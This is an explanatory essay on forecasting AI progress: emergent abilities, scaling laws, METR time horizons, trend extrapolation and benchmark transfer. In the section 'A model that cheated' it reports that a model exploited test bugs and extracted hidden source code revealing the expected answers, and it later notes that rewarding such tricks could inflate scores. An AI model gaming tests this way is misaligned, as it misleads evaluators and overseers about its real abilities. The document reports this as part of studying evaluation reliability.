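*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and collects dozens of examples. On a test of short arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, then improved sharply. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the architecture might be the reason. But PaLM, a later model with a similar architecture and about eight times the compute of the largest GPT-3, beat chance, so GPT-3's failure was poor evidence that scaling would never work on this test.

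*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. An addition problem, for example, can be scored as simply right or wrong, or by the number of correct digits. When the researchers used metrics that gave partial credit, performance rose gradually with model size, as Quanta Magazine reported. Similarly, in the 20-step example, p changes smoothly while p^20 appears to jump.

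Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their tasks, the loss on the right answer improved even among small models whose scores were at chance. They considered the explanation incomplete, because scores also jump on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice and there are no per-step probabilities to multiply. They added that they could not predict from the improving loss at what scale the score would jump.

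Later experiments found jumps that remain when the metric changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. On certain tasks, models improved only once this loss fell below a threshold, whether or not the metric was continuous. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers.

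Chance also affects which capabilities a model has at a given point in training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested models trained to add numbers, using many random seeds, on a dataset that required generalizing to other lengths. The results fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous metric, the largest loss on any token of the answer. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined language models of five sizes, with ten seeds each. Abilities appeared abruptly, at random points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns a task needed.

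If 10% of small models and 90% of large ones acquire a skill, average performance over many random seeds can rise smoothly with size. Each model still either has the skill or lacks it, so a forecaster could predict the probability of success quite well and be wrong about the one large model a company can afford to train.

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that a jump in a pass-or-fail score does not show that anything inside the model changed suddenly. Their argument therefore holds for many reported cases. It does not cover all of them, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, reaches the same conclusion. Even when the choice of metric produces the jump, it matters to anyone who needs the whole task done, since a bridge design with 19 correct calculations out of 20 may be useless.

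Looking inside a model may give some warning before a new ability appears. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tested this in small transformers, using abilities that depend on a known internal mechanism. The ability appeared about 1.19 times as many steps into training as the first sign of its mechanism, so if the sign appeared at step 10,000, the ability would be expected at around step 11,900. The predicted intervals contained the actual time in 39 of 40 cases. The method requires knowing which mechanism to look for, and nobody has established that it works for the largest models.

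### Projecting test scores

A more flexible curve can describe jumps and reversals. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), by Caballero and colleagues, joins several power laws in one formula. With a single break, where one power law gives way to another, it is

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c}\,\big(1+(x/d)^{1/f}\big)^{-gf}$$

Here x is compute or another measure of scale, and y is the error or score. The last factor is close to 1 while x is far below d, and bends the curve once x passes d. The constant g sets how much the slope changes, and f sets how gradually. Each further break adds another such factor with its own d, f and g. Caballero and colleagues report that the formula extrapolates accurately and that a few breaks are usually enough.

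However, training runs much smaller than the scale at which a sharp break occurs give almost no information about it, so the formula can describe a break after the fact more easily than it can predict one. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues that extrapolations from scaling curves are inherently uncertain, and that a single best-fitting curve doesn't show that uncertainty.

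Predicting a model's score on a multiple-choice test requires predicting the probabilities it gives the wrong answers as well as the right one. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 40% chooses correctly if the three wrong options have 20% each, but wrongly if one of them has 60%. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in five families of models on twelve benchmarks. On a typical benchmark, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Dividing the right answer's probability by the total for the available options reduced the share of questions with a correlation that high to 40%, and scoring answers as right or wrong reduced it further. Averaging over many questions does not remove the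 problem, and neither does using a continuous metric that still depends on the wrong options.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that test scores improved smoothly and predictably with scale on 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell, rose and fell, jumped, were very noisy, or showed no trend. Small changes in the set-up could change the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one research group's results followed a clean curve while another's went up and down, although both groups had trained models on the same text collection. Their set-ups differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

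The 39% comes from one study's models and tasks, so it is not a general success rate for forecasts. Some trends may also be missing because the range of models was too narrow. On the reading test BoolQ, one group's results showed no trend, but the other group's models, which covered a wider range of losses, showed a clearer one.

Forecasts are better when developers keep everything but scale the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites a finding that models' accuracy then often follows a simple power law in compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance, but *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical losses can differ substantially in capability.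 This disagreement may come from whether the models compared were built the same way. Du and colleagues found equal performance at equal loss, but only with the training text, tokenizer and architecture all fixed. Loss seems to be a good guide to capability within a family of models that share these features, and a weaker guide between families.

The most accurate recent method replaces the fixed formula with a neural network. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains the network to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped law, and the method also worked for model families outside its training data. But it requires the start of an accuracy curve as input, so it is little help in predicting an ability that has not begun to show. *Forecasting Downstream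 Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* notes that nobody had tested the earlier laws on graduate-level science or olympiad programming, which are closer to what forecasters now want to predict.

### When pretraining is only part of the compute

All these laws treat a model as the product of one kind of training. Developers now also spend a lot of compute on reinforcement learning and on inference (running the finished model).

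Reinforcement learning seems to follow a different curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri and colleagues, found that an S-shaped curve fitted more stably than a power law:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is its starting value, and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The fits leave out the earliest part of training. The test problems come from the same distribution as the training problems, so the curve does not predict success on other kinds of task.

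According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the levelling-off usually appears only late, beyond the compute available to most researchers. Before that, a straight line in log C also fits, and the S-curve and the line each explained over 99% of the variation on average. Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 80%, B is 0.5, and the data cover one factor of ten centred on C_mid. Within the data, the S-curve and the straight line that touches it at C_mid differ by at most 0.2 percentage points. At twice the largest compute, the S-curve predicts 63% and the line 64%. At a hundred times, the S-curve predicts 77% and the line 93%, and the line eventually passes 100%. In the paper's experiments, extrapolation up to twice the compute was highly reliable for mathematics and average scores, and more variable for coding and planning. GPT-4's loss was extrapolated much further, over a factor of ten thousand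 in compute.

Inference compute can change a score without any further training. GPT-5.4's score on the Brainfuck problems rose from 2.5% to 98.8% when it worked as an agent that could run its code. A scaling law whose only input is training compute would predict the same score in both cases. The benefit of a method can also depend on scale. Wei and colleagues reported that asking models to write out their reasoning helped only above about 10^23 training operations, so tests on smaller models would have suggested that the method didn't help.

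A law fitted to pretraining runs may still predict pretraining loss well, but it no longer describes how developers produce the abilities that people want to forecast. Developers can divide the same total training compute differently between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the resulting models can use different amounts of compute to answer a question. Forecasters could add these quantities as inputs, but they would need data from runs in which each one varied separately, which outsiders rarely have. OpenAI did not publish even GPT-4's training compute, and many forecasters plot scores against release dates instead of compute.

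## Forecasting capabilities from trends over time

Anyone can plot scores against release dates, because the plot needs no data on compute. The date stands in for everything that developers change from one model to the next, including compute, training data, training methods and the software around the model. The trend can be very regular and still not show which of these changes produces it.

The best-known example is the time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, introduced the measure in March 2025 and reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

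### From task results to a time horizon

METR's early 2026 suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each model attempts every task six times. To find out how long a task takes people, METR usually pays skilled professionals to do it and averages the times of those who succeed. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, it then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, the chance of success is

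$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When t equals h, p is 50%. The constant β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. With a β of 0.6, which roughly reproduces METR's results, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on 1.2-hour tasks and a 20% chance on 120-hour tasks. It also gives a 99% chance on tasks of about 20 seconds, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

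A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks, but its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Extending that line to a future date is an extrapolation, but the horizons themselves can be extrapolations too. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those, relying on estimates for the others. Once a model succeeds on most of the long tasks, there are few or no tasks near the length at which its success rate would fall to 50%, so the estimate of that length depends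 on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. The uncertainty is already large below that level, as with Opus 4.6, whose uncertainty interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The newest models matter most for the direction of the trend, but their horizons are the hardest to measure.

### A model that cheated

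Horizons can also depend on how METR scores a model's behaviour. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). Cheating means exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

| How METR counts the cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
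|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* noted that, by METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 was about level with one Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, and behind another, Claude Mythos. But the highest estimate of its time horizon is 24 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings, or 18 months of progress if horizons double every four months. Leaving out the runs in which it cheated doesn't solve the problem, because that removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level.

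METR considered none of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of others partly on OpenAI's scores on other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is sensible when someone has to judge a model's risks quickly, but a measurement is no longer an independent test of the trend if the trend was used to interpret it.

### How a difference in slope compounds

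The doubling time depends on which models METR includes in the fit. With the 2026 suite, it is 196 days for models since 2019 (using older estimates for the earliest ones), 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Suppose three forecasters each choose one of these figures and start from Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model with an estimated horizon of 5.3 hours:

| Models fitted | Doubling time | Horizon one year later | Horizon three years later |
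|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 260 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 1,750 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours | 27,000 hours |

The last figure is more than 13 years of full-time work, and the first is about six and a half weeks.

In general, if one forecaster assumes a doubling every four months and another every seven, the ratio of their forecasts after τ months is

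$$2^{\tau/4}\,/\,2^{\tau/7} = 2^{3\tau/28}$$

The ratio is 2.4 after one year and 14.5 after three. It doubles about every nine months, so a difference that measurement error almost hides today will dominate a forecast for 2030.

The choice of tasks affects the slope too. When METR replaced its original 170 tasks with the 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, even though the models were the same. The new estimates for two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower, and the estimate for GPT-5 was 55% higher, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

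### Why error grows even when the trend is right

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) calculated how large the errors in a trend forecast should be if the trend never changes. They studied the costs of technologies such as transistors and solar panels, which often fall by a roughly constant percentage each year. Let y be the logarithm of the cost. In their model, y changes each year by a constant μ plus a random shock with standard deviation K, and the effect of each shock is permanent. This model is called a random walk with drift.

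A forecaster who knows only the last m yearly changes can average them to get an estimate of μ, written μ̂, and predict that y will change by μ̂τ over the next τ years. The error is then

$$\text{error} = \tau(\mu-\hat\mu) + \text{the sum of the next } \tau \text{ shocks}$$

1. The average of m changes has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies the error in this average by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². The estimated slope therefore contributes τ²K²/m.
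2. Each of the τ future shocks has variance K², and independent variances add, so the shocks contribute τK².
3. The past shocks that distorted the slope are independent of the future ones, so the two contributions also add:

$$\text{expected squared error} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

With five yearly changes to learn from, the typical error is 1.1K after one year, 3.2K after five years and 10K after twenty. A longer record reduces only the part of the error that comes from estimating the slope, so even a forecaster who knew μ exactly would have a typical error of 4.5K after twenty years. The error of the straight line fitted to evenly spaced measurements had no such lower limit, because each measurement's noise affected only that measurement.

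Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including DNA sequencing, plastics and household appliances. For each past year, they fitted the previous five changes and predicted up to twenty years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the forecast horizon τ about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. To match their size, they had to assume that a shock in one year partly carries over into the next. They chose the strength of this carry-over to fit the errors, so the match in overall size is weaker evidence than the match in how errors grow.

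Forecasts up to 11 years ahead had no significant bias towards optimism or pessimism. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though there were fewer data.

The test somewhat overstates the accuracy of trend forecasts. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. Forecasters at the time could not have known which technologies to drop.

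Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, by about 57% a year, with a K of 0.83. If AI time horizons were that noisy and a forecaster had six yearly changes to fit, the typical error three years ahead would be a factor of 5.8. A forecast of 100 hours would have a typical range of 17 to 580 hours. METR's points have stayed close to their line so far, so this may overstate the noise. But the calculation assumes that the underlying rate never changes and that horizons keep growing exponentially.

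### Exponentials and S-curves

METR found that an exponential fitted its early data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It also considered an S-shaped logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling. METR rejected this curve because it saw no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings.

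The ceiling is hard to estimate because an S-curve stays close to an exponential until late. It is only 3% below its initial exponential five doublings before its midpoint, 11% below three doublings before, and 33% below one doubling before. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 2.8 to 12 hours, so a single measurement that imprecise would not reveal even a 33% shortfall.

The lack of visible slowing is therefore weak evidence against a ceiling. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) went further in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and argued that METR's data already supported a plateau. They fitted two statistical models to METR's estimates for 15 leading AI models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025.

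The simpler model was a single S-curve with its midpoint on 6 June 2025. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint. METR's estimates for leading models from around that date were 94 minutes (o3, in April) and 109 minutes (Grok 4, in July), so the ceiling must have been about three and a half hours.

METR had already estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4.8 hours on the same tasks in December 2025, though the interval included the ceiling. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval, 5 hours, was above the ceiling. METR had changed its tasks by then, but this raised estimates by at most 55% for the recent models it measured on both suites, too little to explain the gap.

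This S-curve had fitted the existing data best, with an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison was biased towards the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues had fitted it to the horizons themselves, while METR had fitted the exponential to their logarithms. Still, anyone who had chosen between the two curves by this error would have chosen the one that failed within months.

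Their other model multiplies two S-curves, one for the abilities of a base model and one for what reasoning training adds. The curves' midpoints are in November 2024 and June 2026. The product stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off, so measurements from before then could not distinguish the two forecasts.

Later evidence also counts against this forecast. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that progress was still fast, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months on a new set of tasks. This evidence is less conclusive than the evidence against the single S-curve, because horizons on different tasks are not directly comparable.

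Ge and colleagues presented their models as plausible alternatives, not rigorous forecasts, but their reasoning about how an exponential can arise is still useful. Suppose three technologies multiply each other's effects and each follows an equally steep S-curve. On a logarithmic scale, overall growth starts at three times the rate of a single technology, then falls to two times that rate, then to the single rate, and finally to zero as the technologies level off one after another. Growth stays exponential only if new technologies replace the old ones in time, so extending the trend assumes that they will.

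### When the process changes

A regime change is a change in the process that produces a trend, after which a curve fitted to earlier data no longer applies. The clearest recent candidate is the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested eight curves on four measures of progress. It fitted each curve to models released up to a certain date, predicted the later ones, then added another model to the data and repeated the process. It ranked the curves mainly by their error over the next six months.

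Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, predicted best overall on three of the measures: METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index that combines many benchmarks, and an index of mathematics scores. Reasoning models had jumped ahead of the older trend and then improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, a set of coding problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggests that this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions, but there were also few early data points, which made a change harder to detect.

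Predicting later data well is much better evidence for a curve than fitting old data closely. Even so, someone forecasting in early 2024 could not have fitted the winning pair of lines, because there were no reasoning models yet. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well. The forecasts stay close together over six months but not over three years, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

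A regime change also affects how much past data a forecaster should use. In Farmer and Lafond's data, longer records gave better forecasts, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested. If the process changed in 2024, data from older AI models mostly adds bias. But dropping that data shortens the record, and a smaller m in the formula above means a larger error in the slope.

### Has progress doubled in speed?

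In November 2026, METR reported what may be another change. Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main measurement was Anthropic's version of Epoch's combined index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure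 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public record may also mislead. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. The unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, make a lasting increase in that rate more likely.

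The difference matters a great deal for a forecast. Call the progress of an average year before October 2025 one unit, so that the current speed is about two units a year. The future then depends on what happens to that speed:

| Speed from now on | Progress after one year | Progress after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Stays at 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Doubles every year | 2.9 | 8.7 |
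| Doubles with every two units of progress | 3.4 | infinite after 1.44 years |

The last row describes AI that speeds up the research that improves AI. Each doubling of speed then takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Infinite progress is impossible, so actual progress must eventually fall below the curve, but we can't tell from the curve whether this will happen before or after AI becomes far more capable than it is now.

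Growth in a total can also appear to change speed because the mix of its components changes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026 up to that point. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year, and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. Forecasters should therefore fit each company separately before looking for a regime change in the total.

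### How forecasts have turned out

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. For example, in METR's original trend, the time horizon of leading models doubled every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had an estimated horizon of one hour. At that rate, the leading models would have reached 3.3 hours a year later, and with a doubling every four months they would have reached 8 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and the seven-month forecast is below the estimate's entire confidence interval.

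Specialists were surprised as well. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Mowshowitz also thinks events are now several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. When Todd scored past AI forecasts in October 2026, he found that most forecasters had predicted slower progress than actually occurred.

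Past underestimates of AI progress are good evidence that many forecasters gave too little weight to fast progress. They are weaker evidence that forecasters will underestimate it again, because the errors have a common source. If a hundred forecasts all missed the effect of reasoning models, that is closer to one independent error than to a hundred. A forecaster who corrects for past underestimates is also extrapolating, from a short record of forecast errors.

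Forecasts in other fields have erred in the opposite direction for long periods. Farmer and Lafond cite the example of nuclear power in the United States, where cost forecasts were about three times too low for several decades. Correcting for optimism would have improved those forecasts, but the forecasters could not have learned to do so from another technology's record.

### Extending the trend or modelling its causes

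Some forecasters respond to these failures by modeling what drives progress. Defenders of simple trends reply that causal models have more ways to go wrong. Farmer and Lafond forecast 53 technologies without using any information about how the technologies worked, and the forecast errors were large but roughly predictable in size.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from a trend over time with forecasts from Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Production is presumably closer to the cause of falling costs, since manufacturers learn by making things. Yet the two methods nearly always erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

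A trend over time can forecast as well as a causal model if the cause grows steadily. Suppose cost follows Wright's law and equals Q^(−b), where Q is total production. If Q grows as e^(gt), then cost equals e^(−bgt), which is an exponential trend over time. Wright's law and the time trend therefore give the same forecast until production growth changes, when only Wright's law predicts a different path for cost. Similarly, a trend in AI capabilities over time already includes the usual growth in training compute, so a causal model adds little until that growth speeds up or slows down.

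Reinforcement learning shows how a trend could change. Suppose it uses 1% of a company's training compute and its share grows tenfold each year. After two years it would use all of the company's training compute, and from then on it could grow only as fast as the total. If the rapid growth of reinforcement learning caused the faster trend since 2024, progress should slow at that point. Extrapolating from past time horizons would miss this limit, but someone who knows the company's compute budget could calculate when reinforcement learning will reach it.

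Progress can also be faster than the trend predicts. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, and guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of it. If so, a model that predicts progress from compute alone would not have predicted most of the acceleration.

Knowing what causes progress is not enough to forecast it if the size of the effect is poorly known. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR estimated that overall progress was only about twice as fast as before. The employees may have overestimated the benefit, or other parts of research, such as waiting for experiments, may have limited it. A forecaster who had used the 12-fold estimate in a causal model would have predicted far too much progress.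 Ge and colleagues also had a reasonable causal explanation for multiplying two S-curves, but they had to estimate when improvement from reasoning would level off using little more than a year of data on reasoning models.

Extending the trend seems the better default for a year or so, as long as its main inputs keep growing as before. Causal models become more useful over longer periods, and when there is separate evidence about an input, such as chip orders or the share of research that AI does. They need that evidence because the trend alone is rarely enough to work out both the causes and their effects.

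Neither approach justifies the common inference that progress will probably be slower than an unreliable trend predicts. In Farmer and Lafond's model, the shocks are as likely to speed progress up as to slow it down. For the forecast of 100 hours with a typical error of a factor of 5.8, an outcome above 580 hours is as likely as one below 17. The average outcome is about 470 hours, because the high outcomes exceed the forecast by far more hours than the low ones fall short of it. Greater uncertainty raises the average but leaves the median at 100. To expect slower progress, a forecaster needs evidence of something that will slow it, such as a shortage of chips, electricity or money.

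## Whether a benchmark score carries over to other work

We could forecast a benchmark score perfectly and still not know how well the model will do work outside the benchmark. A benchmark is a sample of tasks, and the score estimates a model's average success rate on tasks of that kind. The tasks in an office or laboratory come from a different distribution, so predicting a model's performance there from its score means predicting across a distribution shift, with whole tasks as the inputs. Image classifiers are a useful first example because researchers have tested thousands of them on both familiar and shifted images.

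### Image classifiers on rebuilt tests

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) found that models lost 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points on a rebuilt ImageNet test set.

Chance could not explain the drop, since with 10,000 new ImageNet images it would move a score by only about one point. A decade of tuning models to suit the old test images did not explain it either, because the newest models had gone through the most tuning but lost the least accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the old ImageNet test.

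The drop in accuracy was about as large as the gain from several years of progress. On a more lenient measure, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses, the best model of 2018 scored 96% on the old ImageNet test and 90% on the new one. The winner of a 2013 competition had scored 89% on the old test.

The order of the models hardly changed, however. A benchmark score can therefore predict how models will rank on new tasks, and how fast successive models will improve on them, even when it is a poor guide to their success rates. The ranking is enough for choosing between two models, but forecasting when AI will be able to do a job requires knowing both the success rate and how fast it is improving.

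Whether the trend carried over depends on the scale. Here are an early CIFAR-10 network and the best one that Recht and colleagues tested:

| Model | Old test | New test | Gap in points | Gap on probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 0.44 |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |

In percentage points, progress was faster on the new test (18.0 points, against 9.9 on the old one). It looks slower when measured by the error rate, which fell by a factor of 5 on the new test and 7.2 on the old one. The probit scale replaces each accuracy with the number z for which Φ(z) equals that accuracy, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. On that scale, accuracy improved by almost the same amount on both tests, so the gap between them stayed nearly constant.

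### When the relation holds and when it breaks

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of more than 3,000 trained models on familiar and shifted data. The shifts included rebuilt test sets, artificial fog and satellite images from later years. When accuracy on shifted data was plotted against accuracy on familiar data, with both on the probit scale, the models lay close to a straight line in most cases. For the rebuilt ImageNet test, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models. Using less training data or stopping training early moved a model along the line, and old methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line as neural networks.

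That relation is much tighter than the theory of distribution shift requires, and it did not hold everywhere. Among models that were 95% accurate on tissue samples from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Large differences remained even after averaging ten training runs of each model. The relation was also weak when the researchers added a common type of random noise to CIFAR-10 images. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, accuracy did follow a line, but the line for models pretrained on ImageNet was different from the line for models trained from scratch. A forecaster who had fitted the line to the older models, trained from scratch, would have mispredicted the accuracy of the newer, pretrained ones.

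Models that are more accurate on familiar data can even be less accurate on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that wrong labels in the training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to cause this. Presumably a model uses the irrelevant features to memorise the wrong labels, which does little harm until those features change.

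If developers' training rewards tricks such as exploiting bugs, AI agents' benchmark scores could also rise while their usefulness falls. GPT-5.6 Sol's habit of exploiting bugs could have raised its score on METR's tests, but it would be useless or harmful in most jobs.

### How benchmark tasks differ from ordinary work

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, listed several differences between its tasks and real ones. A program could score every task, which limits how open-ended a task can be. The agent worked alone, in an environment that changed only through the agent's actions. Few tasks required careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake had serious consequences in few of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that real workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks,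 that goals shift along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good.

METR scored its tasks for "messiness" using 16 such factors. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that no model in that study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result. This is a fair point about how well models did on messy tasks in early 2025, but it doesn't show whether they were improving more slowly on those tasks, which matters more for a forecast.

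Witkin also criticises the human times. METR drew on 286 successful attempts for 97 of its 170 tasks, about three per task, mostly by engineers in its employees' professional network. It paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. If all the recorded times were twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon would be too, but the doubling time would be the same. Leaked solutions, which also worry Witkin, could affect the trend itself. About a third of the tasks he checked had public solutions, and if newer models have memorised more of them than older ones did, the trend is too steep.

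Realistic tasks aren't always harder for AI than benchmark tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher notes that by February 2026 agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, though imperfectly. These projects would take a person weeks or months, far longer than the agents' measured time horizons. But the researcher also calls them very well specified, and a compiler is unusually easy to test, so apart from their length they resemble benchmark tasks.

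### METR's November 2026 update

METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. The time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

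Models did worse on tasks where no program can check the answer. In one task, they had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models made some progress on evaluation design. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But a doubling time can't be calculated from two verbal grades. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

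The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can grade the answers. If this is right, models should remain better at work a computer can check than at other work for as long as developers depend on automatic rewards. The gap could shrink quickly if developers find a good substitute.

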